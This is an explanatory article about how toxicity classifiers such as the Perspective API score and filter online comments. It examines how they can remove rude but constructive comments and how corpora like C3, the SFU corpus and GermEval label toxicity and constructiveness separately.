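# Toxicity classifiers for online comments and the removal of constructive content

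## How comment filters work and how they lose useful content

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes the text of an online comment and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to find the comment rude or abusive. Because of the volume of comments they receive, news sites, forums and social platforms use classifiers to decide which ones to delete, hide or send to a human moderator. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the New York Times has employed full-time comment moderators since 2007, but that many other publishers could not moderate properly and shut their comment sections. A classifier lets a site keep comments open with a smaller staff. It can also remove content that people wanted to read, because a comment can insult somebody and still contain an argument, evidence, a personal experience or a proposal,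 and deletion removes the whole comment.

Kolhatkar and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 12,000 comments from the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, creating the Constructive Comments Corpus (C3). In one comment, a reader responds to a column thanking Hillary Clinton. The reader opens with "Please stop whining", calls Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon" and calls Clinton craven in her lust for power. The reader then argues that neither candidate represents their gender well, so the next woman to run should outshine the man rather than sink to his level. The newspaper's own moderation had let this comment stand, but an automatic filter might remove it.

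### From text to score

For most of the past decade, the score could well have come from the Perspective API, a free web service that returned a toxicity score for any text a site sent it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it on 23 February 2017 after testing it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia (Fortune, 2017). At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Much of the research on toxic comments, and much of the vocabulary, comes from this service.

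Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive others out of the conversation. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw labeled its training examples. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower rated comments, including posts from the pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. A copy of Perspective's documentation republished by the software project ModsysML instead lists three to ten raters per comment and gives the merging rule: if six of ten raters tag a comment as toxic, its label is 0.6.

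Training then fits a model to the labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version that Jigsaw launched for ten additional languages in December 2021, with 38 million labelled records behind it. For a comment with label *y*, the model outputs a score *p*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce a penalty known as cross-entropy:

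−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is smallest when the score *p* equals the label *y*. If each label is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, a score of 0.9 is therefore meant as a prediction that about nine in ten people would call that comment toxic.

In practice the score is less precise than that. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any ordinary comment section, and that the resulting scores do not track agreement among raters. A comment scoring 0.9 ranks above one scoring 0.6, but neither score can safely be read as a percentage of readers. Rieder and Skop stress that the score also does not measure severity. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that half the readers miss.

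The instructions given to raters also differed from the public definition, which calls a comment toxic if it is rude *and* likely to drive people away. The instructions that Rieder and Skop found cover a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. The difference matters for comments like the one on Trump and Clinton, because a rater who thought such a comment rude should have marked it toxic even if they would happily have stayed to argue with it.

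Raters also answered yes-or-no questions about profanity, sexual content, identity-based attacks, insults and threats. None of these questions was about whether the comment made a substantive point. Jigsaw built separate models from moderators' decisions at The New York Times, and some of them scored qualities such as incoherence or lack of substance, but the main toxicity score came from the crowd workers' ratings.

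Both the raters and the model also judged each comment without the conversation around it. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this in *Toxicity Detection* by giving 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of raters, one of which also saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. The majority label changed for 13 comments, with nine becoming toxic in context and four becoming non-toxic. The sample is small, but it suggests that raters without context miss toxicity more often than they label harmless comments toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an argument that followed a long angry opening could not affect the score.

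### From score to action

The system acts on a comment only when its score reaches a threshold. The site chooses the threshold and the action.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the comment on Trump and Clinton scores 0.87. On a news site running the commenting software Talk, this exceeds the default threshold of 0.8. According to *Toxic Comments*, Coral's documentation for this feature, the commenter then sees a warning and can rewrite the comment. If the new version scores below 0.8, it appears normally. Otherwise, the software holds it in a queue, unpublished, until a moderator, who can see the score, accepts or rejects it. Discourse's plugin documentation suggests warning users at about 0.85 and flagging posts for moderators at about 0.9. On a forum with those settings, the same comment would trigger a warning but would still be published if the commenter chose to post it anyway.

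Perspective's documentation, as copied by ModsysML, suggests that a site with few moderators might publish comments that score below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. It suggests that a large publisher might review every comment and spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain. Rieder and Skop describe a browser extension called Tune, which left the comments in place and let each reader decide how much toxicity to see.

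Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because models always make some mistakes. The service did not enforce this advice. It returned a score and left the client to decide how to use it. Human review protects a useful comment only if a moderator gets to it in time. If a discussion is over by the evening, few people will read a comment approved the next morning.

Filters can also lead to more comments. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compares comment sections at The New York Times before and after the newspaper adopted machine-assisted moderation. Afterwards, the Times opened comments on more articles, mostly on soft news and, to a lesser extent, on contentious social issues. The quality of published comments barely changed across eight measures. This is a benefit to weigh against the loss of useful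 comments, but the study doesn't measure that loss because it covers only published comments, not rejected ones.

### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The last day of operation will be 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

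Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rerun its part in them. Comparisons over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text snippets for testing language models, about 10,000 snippets moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. A site that kept its threshold fixed through such an update could have seen its removals change sharply. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference for later work. They argue that researchers should own and govern their measurement tools instead of relying on a company's.

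Most of the information about what sites are moving to comes from support forums and vendors' announcements, which are weak evidence of how well any of it works. Falco (2026), in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the Discourse support forum, tells users to switch to the software's AI and automation features. An earlier reply in the thread says that a general language model is attractive because it can do what Perspective did and adapt to the particular community. One forum owner had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for the job and was told that it was several versions out of date. OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, says that it has built large language models for moderation, and commercial services such as Moderation API advertise themselves as replacements for Perspective.

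The options differ in who decides what counts as toxic. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it carries over Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories and can change its model without changing the model's name, which Hartmann and colleagues regard as a repeat of the dependence on Jigsaw. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, take a written policy along with the comment. This is the most interesting change for useful but rude comments, because a site's policy can now say that a comment with a serious argument should go to a moderator even if it contains an insult. Perspective's toxicity score did not allow such an instruction. However, whoever writes the policy now defines toxicity, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track versions of these prompts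 no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

### Two ways to lose a useful comment

A constructive comment contributes to the discussion, for example by offering a reason, evidence, experience or a proposal, though datasets define the term differently. A comment can be only toxic, only constructive, both or neither, and C3 contains an example of each.

| | Constructive | Not constructive |
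|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | The comment on Trump and Clinton: insults, plus an argument about what kind of woman should run next | "Another load of tosh from a GTA Liberal." (GTA: the Toronto area) |
| **Not toxic** | A reader recalls a strategist telling a candidate to promise daycare for the votes, with no need to deliver it | "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" |

A toxicity filter is supposed to remove the top row and leave the bottom row alone. It can lose constructive comments from both.

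Losses from the bottom row are errors called false positives, in which the classifier gives a high score to a comment that human raters do not find toxic. In an early and well-known case, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data. Raters had correctly labelled most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender as toxic, but the model learned to associate the terms themselves with toxicity and applied the label to harmless sentences too. Better data and better models can reduce errors of this kind.

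A site can lose useful content from the top row even when the classifier makes no error. The comment on Trump and Clinton is rude, as most raters would presumably agree, so a classifier is right to give it a high score. If the site then deletes the comment, it removes the argument along with the insults. This is over-removal if the comment's value to the discussion outweighs the harm of leaving it up, which the classifier does not judge. Deleting a harmless, useful comment because of a false positive is also over-removal.

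The usual measures of a classifier's quality cover only its errors. *Precision* is the fraction of flagged comments that are toxic. *Recall* is the fraction of all toxic comments that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the fraction of non-toxic comments that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision and raises the false positive rate.

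These measures don't count the constructive comments a filter removes, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 comments, 100 are toxic, and 15 of those are also constructive. A filter flags 90 comments, 72 of them toxic and 18 not, so its precision is 80%, its recall 72% and its false positive rate 2%. The 72 include 11 of the 15 toxic and constructive comments, and 9 of the 18 false positives are also constructive. If the site deletes everything flagged, it loses 20 constructive comments. A perfect filter, which flags all 100 toxic comments and nothing else, would keep the 9 constructive false positives but remove the 4 toxic and constructive comments that the first filter missed, so the site would still lose 15.

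A toxicity classifier's high accuracy doesn't show how many useful comments it would remove. Lees and colleagues report that their larger model scored 0.977 out of a maximum of 1 on English comments from Perspective's live traffic. This score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Because the test compares ratings only with toxicity labels, it counts a high rating for a rude comment with a good argument as a success. Measuring how many such comments a filter removes requires labeling the same comments for usefulness as well.

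## Labelling comments for toxicity and usefulness separately

A toxicity label mostly describes the manner of a comment, and a constructiveness label describes what it contributes, so both can apply at once. Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus*, had people label 1,121 comments from The Globe and Mail for each property separately. All three crowd workers who read the comment on Trump and Clinton called it toxic, and two also called it constructive. A professional moderator gave it both labels. A single scale from bad to good would not have let these raters record both judgments.

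A labelling form therefore needs separate questions for toxicity and constructiveness, and raters must be free to answer yes to both. Defining the two properties is harder, and the definitions can largely determine how many comments in a corpus are labelled toxic or constructive.

### Rude manner and intolerant content

The word "toxic" covers both an insult and a demand that some group lose its rights. *Democracy online* (Papacharissi, 2004) separated the two in a study of political newsgroups, an early form of online forum. Two coders read 268 messages. They marked a message as impolite if it contained, for example, name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or words in capitals. They marked it as uncivil if the writer threatened democracy, stereotyped a group or threatened other people's rights. One participant argued, without using rude words, that gay people were not equal and so had no claim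 to what everybody else had. Papacharissi found this kind of message more alarming than a rude one. Participants often apologised for rudeness but never retracted attacks on a group.

The terms have since changed. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini uses "incivility" for a rude manner and "intolerance" for attacks on people's equal standing or rights. Under Rossini's test, a comment is merely uncivil if it would make the same point without the swear word or insult. A claim that people on welfare should not vote is intolerant however polite the wording.

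Rossini's coders applied the two labels independently to 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, did the same for 2,030 internet memes. All three studies found every combination:

| | Rude only | Rude and intolerant | Intolerant only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papacharissi, newsgroup messages | 15% | 7% | 8% | 70% |
| Rossini, comments on news | 34% | 4% | 4% | 58% |
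| Herrmann and colleagues, memes | 13% | 31% | 6% | 50% |

The Brazilian row follows from Rossini's totals: 37.8% of comments were uncivil, 7.8% were intolerant, and 10.8% of the uncivil ones were also intolerant. About nine in ten uncivil comments therefore did not attack anyone's equal standing. A filter that detected only incivility would have missed about half of the intolerant comments, which were politely worded. The memes come from a collection that researchers built to test hate detectors, so their high rate of intolerance is weak evidence about ordinary posts.

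Herrmann and colleagues warn that a single "hateful" label can lead a system to remove legitimate disagreement while missing politely worded attacks. In their experiments, models trained on finer labels were less likely to miss harmful memes. Separate labels therefore don't necessarily reduce the number of removals, but they let a site choose what to remove.

The distinction also supports an argument against removing all incivility. Rossini found that uncivil comments had about 61% higher odds of including a reason for the opinion expressed. (The coders counted any attempt at an explanation, whatever its quality.) Rossini adds that people in power have long dismissed protest movements as uncivil, so a rule against rudeness can most restrict the people with the least say over it. People also disagree about what is rude, so a site that removes all rude comments imposes one group's standards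 on everyone else.

But rudeness drives people away even when it comes with an argument. Papacharissi cites research on an Indian newsgroup in which "flaming", or hostile outbursts, discouraged people from joining the discussion. Rossini accepts that incivility attracts people who enjoy a heated debate and repels those who avoid conflict. A study of posted comments can't count the comments that people who avoid conflict decided not to write. A good argument usually doesn't need the insult, either. Papacharissi observed that participants who concentrated on making a valid case were seldom impolite, and that others treated rudeness as a flaw in an argument.

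Neither side of this dispute gives a reason to merge the labels. If a comment's rudeness does harm and its argument is useful, someone has to weigh the two, and a merged label doesn't record them separately.

It would also help to record the target of an insult, because calling Trump a buffoon is probably less likely to drive a reader out of a discussion than insulting the reader directly. About two-thirds of the impolite messages in Papacharissi's study insulted another participant, while about two-thirds of the attacks on groups or rights concerned people who were not present. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) uses 18 categories of target, which separate political leaders from their supporters.

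### Defining the two properties

Moderators do not share a definition of "toxic" that a researcher could adopt. Iyer (2024), in *Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation*, summarises interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. The moderators applied "toxic" to an exchange, a user or a whole group, and often could not explain how they had reached a decision. A labelling project therefore has to write its own definition and give raters examples.

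The meaning of "constructive" is no more settled. For the SFU corpus, Kolhatkar and colleagues sought 100 answers to an online survey about what the word means for news comments, and based their definition on the replies. They define a constructive comment as one that is intended to create "a civil dialogue", is relevant to the article, and does not merely aim to provoke an emotional response. It typically addresses specific points with appropriate evidence.

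The first of these conditions makes civility part of the definition of usefulness. The comment on Trump and Clinton is far from civil, so a rater who took the definition literally would have trouble calling it constructive. The one worker who said no may have been following the instructions. When the moderator reviewed 222 of the crowd's labels, nearly all of the disagreements were over comments that only the crowd had called constructive. The moderator's reasons included that a comment was insulting and disrespectful, or that it was sarcastic and lacked evidence. A corpus labelled with this definition will tend to show less overlap between toxic and constructive comments than one labelled for content alone.

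GermEval is a series of competitions for software that processes German text. *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task*, by Risch, Stoll and colleagues (2021), describes a different scheme, in which trained coders labelled 4,188 comments from the Facebook page of a political talk show as toxic, engaging or fact-claiming, in any combination. "Engaging" had earlier meant that a comment drew replies or reactions. The organisers widened the term to cover comments that are rational, respond to others or show respect.

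C3, which Kolhatkar and other colleagues published after the SFU corpus, and GermEval both break their labels down into features. The lists agree on substance and differ on manners:

| Feature of the comment | In C3 | In GermEval 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | Constructive | Engaging |
| Gives evidence or further information | Constructive | Engaging |
| Tells of personal experience | Constructive | Engaging |
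| Addresses specific points (C3) or argues for a thesis (GermEval) | Constructive | Engaging |
| Encourages dialogue | Constructive | Not on the list |
| Shows empathy, gives praise or greets politely | Not on the list | Engaging |
| Is sarcastic | Non-constructive | Toxic |
| Disrespects others' views | Non-constructive | Toxic if it insults or discredits |
| Is provocative | Non-constructive | Not on the list |
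| Is irrelevant or lacks substance | Non-constructive | Not on the list |
| Uses vulgar language or repeated capitals, or accuses somebody of lying | Not on the list | Toxic |

Suppose somebody comments under an article about a new parking garage, "Oh brilliant, another garage. The last one is half empty, so buy some buses." In GermEval, the comment is engaging because it gives an argument and a proposal, and it is also toxic if the coders hear biting mockery in the first sentence. In the SFU corpus, a rater could call it toxic because it is sarcastic, but not constructive because it isn't civil. The comment could therefore add to the overlap between toxic and useful comments in GermEval but not in the SFU corpus.

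"Constructive" can also have a narrower meaning. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, labelled 7,388 English and Danish posts from Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a far-right platform. They call a comment constructive if it takes a prosocial stance, for example by objecting to hostility, comforting a victim or offering reasoned criticism. Explaining why somebody is a racist counts, but just calling them one doesn't. A comment can be both hateful and constructive. This definition suits research on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or abusive speech, but it could miss an unemotional policy proposal, such as one about daycare subsidies.

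Under this definition, 19.5% of the posts were constructive. In GermEval's training data, 26.7% of comments were engaging, and in C3, 54% were constructive. The definitions explain only some of the gap, since the platforms and sampling methods also differ, but the percentages still measure different things.

Kolhatkar and colleagues summarise two other ways to find good comments, one from Yahoo News and one from The New York Times. The Yahoo News Annotated Comments Corpus labels whole threads as constructive if the conversation is engaging, respectful or informative. It labels individual comments for qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, but not for constructiveness. Kolhatkar and colleagues used comments from its non-constructive threads as examples of non-constructive comments, and acknowledged that this adds errors. A constructive comment in one of those threads gets the wrong label,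 and a toxicity filter might well remove such a comment.

The New York Times highlights exemplary comments as "NYT Picks". A 2015 study found that Picks had better arguments than other comments, included personal experience more often, and were longer, averaging 127 words compared with 82. A Pick is good evidence that a professional valued the comment, but the lack of one does not mean that a moderator judged the comment useless. Because the newspaper displays Picks as models for other readers, moderators have a reason to pass over a strong argument that comes with an insult.

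### Asking about features one by one

The moderator's objections to the SFU labels led to the checklist in C3. Workers read the comment and then the newspaper article it responded to. They said whether they agreed with the comment's views, ticked any of the five constructive and five non-constructive features that applied, and judged whether the comment was constructive overall. Kolhatkar and colleagues collected three to five answers per comment, at 8 cents each, from workers in four English-speaking countries. The crowdsourcing platform mixed in test questions with known answers and dropped workers who got fewer than 70% right. A comment counted as constructive if more than half of its workers judged it constructive overall.

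Kolhatkar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which gives each checklist item a weight for how much it raises or lowers the chance that a comment is judged constructive. Lack of substance had the largest weight, at −1.17, followed by irrelevance at −0.84. Encouraging dialogue had a weight of 0.77 and proposing a solution 0.74. Sarcasm, disrespect and provocation had weights of only about −0.4 each, smaller in magnitude than the 0.58 for evidence. The raters seem to have cared more about substance than manners. Although C3 lists disrespect as non-constructive, a disrespectful comment that made a specific point and supported it with evidence could still be judged constructive.

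The checklist may have changed the verdicts. A worker who has ticked "sarcastic" in a list of non-constructive features has a reason to answer no to the final question. Kolhatkar and colleagues acknowledge that asking several questions together could have had an effect, but they did not measure it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) shows that such effects can be large. It randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The versions produced considerably different shares of hateful and offensive labels, and models trained on the resulting labels made different predictions.

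GermEval's rule for combining features is simpler than C3's, because one feature is enough. A comment containing only a polite greeting counts as engaging, whereas a comment in C3 can have several constructive features and still be judged unconstructive overall. Counting courtesy as engaging mattered little, since of the 865 engaging comments in GermEval's training data, 506 contained an argument and only 30 a polite greeting. Counting sarcasm as toxic probably mattered a great deal, because it was the most common toxic feature, present in 419 of the 1,122 toxic comments.

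Some of those 419 comments presumably had another toxic feature. Outsiders can't check how many would no longer be labelled toxic if sarcasm did not count, because Risch and colleagues released only the three overall labels. The SFU corpus includes every rater's judgment as well as the majority vote, which is the better practice because someone who disagrees with a definition can rebuild the labels without paying for new ones.

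Other corpora more fully separate a comment's manner from its contribution. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes 11,973 news comments with separate labels for constructiveness, respect, curiosity, empathy, alienation and moral outrage, so a comment can be labelled constructive but not respectful. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021) uses 44,355 comments from The Globe and Mail with individual labels for hostile, dismissive, condescending and sarcastic comments, among others. A site that allows sarcasm can leave that label out. However, these comments are at most 250 characters long, which leaves little room for an argument.

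C3's workers did not label comments for toxicity, and its toxicity scores come from Perspective. A comment that appears both toxic and constructive in C3 may therefore be a false positive that no reader would find rude. To distinguish these false positives from constructive comments that are actually toxic, people have to label the same comments for both toxicity and constructiveness.

Toxic comments are also scarce in most comment sections, so a random sample contains few that are both toxic and useful. *SMTCE* (2022) describes a Vietnamese corpus of 10,000 comments labelled for both qualities, but drops the toxicity task because so few of the comments are toxic. *Annotator in the Loop* uses a model to select comments likely to have the qualities being studied. This gives raters more relevant comments to label, but the resulting percentages no longer describe the comment section as a whole.

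### How much context to show

Raters can't judge whether a comment is relevant to an article they haven't seen. In one example from C3, a reader responded to a Globe and Mail editorial that criticised Alberta's government for banning a right-wing media outlet from its news conferences. The reader asked who issues press credentials and suggested a rule for the whole country. The crowd labelled the comment constructive. The moderator who checked the labels disagreed, having read the editorial closely and concluded that the commenter had missed its point.

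C3 and the SFU corpus include only top-level comments, which respond to the article, so they avoid the harder problem of labelling replies to other readers. GermEval's coders saw the discussion topic and a user identifier, and also picked up the course of a discussion as they worked through it. The raters of the 44,355 short comments saw no context.

A small 2020 experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggested that raters miss some toxic comments when they can't see the preceding one. "Great argument!" could look friendly to a rater who doesn't know that it answers someone who has just called another editor stupid. In the researchers' larger set of Wikipedia comments, raters without context found 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic, and raters with context found 1.5% of another 10,000 toxic. This difference is consistent with the small experiment, but because the two groups read different comments,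 it doesn't show how many individual labels would have changed with context.

In early trials, workers who saw all the preceding comments tended to ignore them. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore showed only one preceding comment. To make sure workers read it, they asked whether it was less, more or equally toxic compared with the comment being labelled.

Context has helped classifiers less. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that it improved their classifiers. Six years later, Dencker and colleagues trained four newer models with and without the preceding comment. With it, the best average result rose only from 81.6% to 82.0%, and one model did two points worse. Raters should still see context, because if a reply's label depends on the comment before it, a label assigned without that comment is wrong, whether or not a model can learn the difference.

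### Choosing raters and checking their agreement

Crowd workers, moderators and researchers apply the same definition differently. In C3, a moderator checked 100 comments and agreed with the crowd on 87. In most of the other 13 cases, the crowd had called the comment constructive and the moderator had not. One of these comments read, in full, "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted." The moderator objected that it proposed nothing and left no room for other views. If crowd workers are more generous than moderators, using their labels will give a higher estimate of how many useful comments a filter removes.

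Expertise can matter even more for labelling incivility and intolerance. Two experts who labelled memes for Herrmann and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance. Kappa between either expert and a trained non-expert was only about 0.4. The experts relabelled the memes they had disagreed on, which may explain some of the gap.

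A rater's background may also affect the labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) offers a design for testing this on 25,500 news comments, of which a third mention LGBTQ people, a third mention African Americans and a third mention neither. A site could use this design to compare labels from raters inside and outside each group.

Raters might also call a comment constructive just because they agree with it. In C3, agreement with a comment and judging it constructive had a correlation of 0.56. Kolhatkar and colleagues therefore looked at comments whose views at least one rater agreed with and at least one disagreed with, and randomly picked one rater from each side for each comment. The two raters gave the same answer on constructiveness 81.2% of the time.

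This rules out the idea that "constructive" only means "I agree", but raters may still be somewhat biased. Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement that Kolhatkar and colleagues use, was 0.57 for these opposed pairs and averaged 0.71 for the whole corpus. Raters may have favoured comments from their own side, or comments that divide people may be harder to judge. The 81.2% figure also doesn't show which rater said yes when the two differed. If it was usually the one who shared the commenter's view, a site should choose raters with varied opinions.

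Alpha compares the disagreement that raters show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement is important for rare labels. Suppose two raters each label a random 10% of comments toxic. They agree that a comment is not toxic 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and that it is toxic 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Their total agreement is 82%, but their alpha is 0 because all of that agreement is due to chance.

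The SFU corpus shows the problem in practice. Agreement on toxicity was 82% in a sample of 100 annotations, but alpha for the full set was 0.18. Kolhatkar and colleagues suspect their four-level scale, because the calculation treated "mildly toxic" against "toxic" as a complete disagreement. The corpora vary widely:

| Corpus | Alpha, constructive or engaging | Alpha, toxic or hateful |
|---|---|---|
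| SFU corpus | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| C3 | 0.71 | No human labels |
| GermEval 2021, individual features in training data | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| Dencker and colleagues, English tweets | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Dencker and colleagues, Danish tweets | 0.36 | 0.58 |

C3's improvement on the SFU corpus is encouraging, but it can't all be attributed to the checklist, because C3 also used more experienced workers and more of them per comment. GermEval's figures come from four trained coders and only 105 comments. The perfect score was for polite greetings, which appear in about 1% of the training data, so the 105 comments probably included about one such greeting.

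Weak agreement between raters especially distorts the count of comments that are both toxic and constructive, because there are so few of them. The invented site from earlier has 100 toxic comments, of which 15 are constructive. If raters misjudge constructiveness in one toxic comment out of ten, in both directions, they miss 1.5 of the 15 and wrongly add 8.5 of the other 85. They then report about 22, so random error alone has increased the count by nearly half. Extra raters for every toxic comment are worth paying for, and they cost little because toxic comments are few.

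### Language models as raters

No site can pay five people to read every comment it receives, so the obvious next step is for a language model to apply the form. A written rubric can separate manner from contribution more strictly than most forms for people have done. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) includes the full instructions its researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for rating politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. The model must rate only the author's manner and ignore whether the claim is true. Sarcasm and swearing for emphasis score 1, and whoever uses the ratings can decide later whether that counts as toxic.

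*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answered both kinds of question about comments that programmers had written on each other's code. Two of the researchers rated 100 of the same comments and resolved their disagreements. The model's ratings matched theirs perfectly on civility, but agreement was lower on relevance (kappa 0.85) and clarity (kappa 0.64). Insults in code reviews are probably less inventive than those in newspaper comments, so the perfect civility score may not carry over to news sites.

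People and models also differ in how consistent they are. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), eight student assistants marked which replies on X check a fact. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.43 on the first 100 comments and 0.61 by the time they had labelled all 500. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, labelled a separate sample of 1,000 comments. The average kappa was 0.88 when the same model labelled a comment twice, but 0.64 between different models. Checking a model's labels by running it again therefore makes them look more reliable than comparing them with another model's labels does.

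Cases that are hard for people to judge tend to be hard for models too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. A language model acting as judge matched the human verdict best where the people agreed most. People may well disagree about comments that are both rude and useful, as they did about the comment on Trump and Clinton. A model could do well on average and still be unreliable on these comments, so a site should test it on them separately.

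Dencker and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on labelling the same comments for both hostility and constructiveness. They trained smaller models to do this, and the best reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.79 for constructive comments and 0.67 for hateful ones. Their models also clearly outperformed Jev, a commercial model designed for fast text classification, especially in Danish.

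All of these comparisons treat the human label as the right answer, which may be unfair to the models. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu and Tian (2026) had five language models and three trained people sort 2,560 messages from teachers using a list of 72 codes. On a scale where 1 means identical codes, the people's overlap with one another was 0.52, and the models' overlap with the people was 0.30. But an expert who compared 855 pairs of answers without knowing their source preferred the human answer 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. On several codes, the expert thought the people were wrong even though they had agreed with each other. This is one expert's opinion on a different kind of text, but the method would transfer easily to comments. Where a model and the raters disagree, someone should judge the comment without knowing which label came from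 the model.

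## Counting how often toxic comments are constructive

When people have labelled the same comments for both toxicity and constructiveness, anyone can count how many got both labels. The count means little without a comparison, because two common labels will often coincide by chance. If half of all comments are constructive and a fifth are toxic, a tenth should be both even if the two properties have nothing to do with each other. In general:

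expected overlap = toxic comments × constructive comments ÷ all comments

The odds ratio puts the comparison into a single number. It is the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments among the constructive comments, divided by the same ratio among the remaining comments. An odds ratio of 1 means that toxic comments are constructive as often as non-toxic ones. A lower value means they are constructive less often, and a higher value means they are constructive more often.

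### The Globe and Mail comments

In *Constructive Language in News Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) counted how often toxicity and constructiveness overlapped in 1,121 comments that later went into the SFU corpus. The comments responded to ten opinion articles in The Globe and Mail, with about 100 for each article. Crowd workers rated the comments on four levels of toxicity. "Mildly toxic" covered anger, frustration and anything that only some people would find toxic. "Toxic" meant sarcasm, ridicule or aggressive disagreement, and "very toxic" meant abusive language, insults and personal attacks.

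Of the constructive comments, 17.89% were toxic to some degree, compared with 21.42% of the others. Kolhatkar and Taboada give only percentages for each level, but multiplying them by the size of each group recovers the number of comments:

| Toxicity | Constructive | Not constructive | Constructive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 495 | 407 | 55% |
| Mildly toxic | 97 | 80 | 55% |
| Toxic | 8 | 27 | 23% |
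| Very toxic | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| All | 603 | 518 | 54% |

If all three levels are counted as toxic, 108 comments were both toxic and constructive, compared with the 118 expected if toxicity and constructiveness were independent. The odds ratio is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.08, so in a sample of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kolhatkar and Taboada conclude that constructive comments were as likely to be toxic as other comments, and that the two properties are "orthogonal", meaning that neither predicts the other. The counts support this for mild toxicity, which accounts for 177 of the 219 toxic comments. Mildly toxic comments were constructive exactly as often as non-toxic ones.

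Kolhatkar and Taboada report no significant difference in toxicity levels between constructive and non-constructive comments, but their own percentages show one at the stronger levels. Only 42 comments were toxic or very toxic, and 11 of those were constructive, compared with about 23 expected if toxicity and constructiveness were independent. The odds ratio is 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.59. A gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

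Some of this gap may come from the labelling, since the definition of "constructive" included civil dialogue. The same workers also labelled toxicity and constructiveness, so annoyance at a comment's tone may have lowered their rating of its content. Weak agreement on toxicity has the opposite effect, because random labelling errors make toxicity look less related to constructiveness. Forty-two comments from ten articles are too few to separate these effects.

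Kolhatkar and Taboada illustrate the overlap with a comment arguing that if it is wrong to vote against somebody because of their gender, it must also be wrong to vote for them because of it. The commenter also wonders how many votes Clinton got for being a woman. According to the paper, two of three workers called this comment constructive, and all three called it toxic or very toxic, although it insults nobody. The later paper on the SFU corpus reports the same votes for the much ruder comment on Trump and Clinton, so the earlier paper may have printed the wrong comment.

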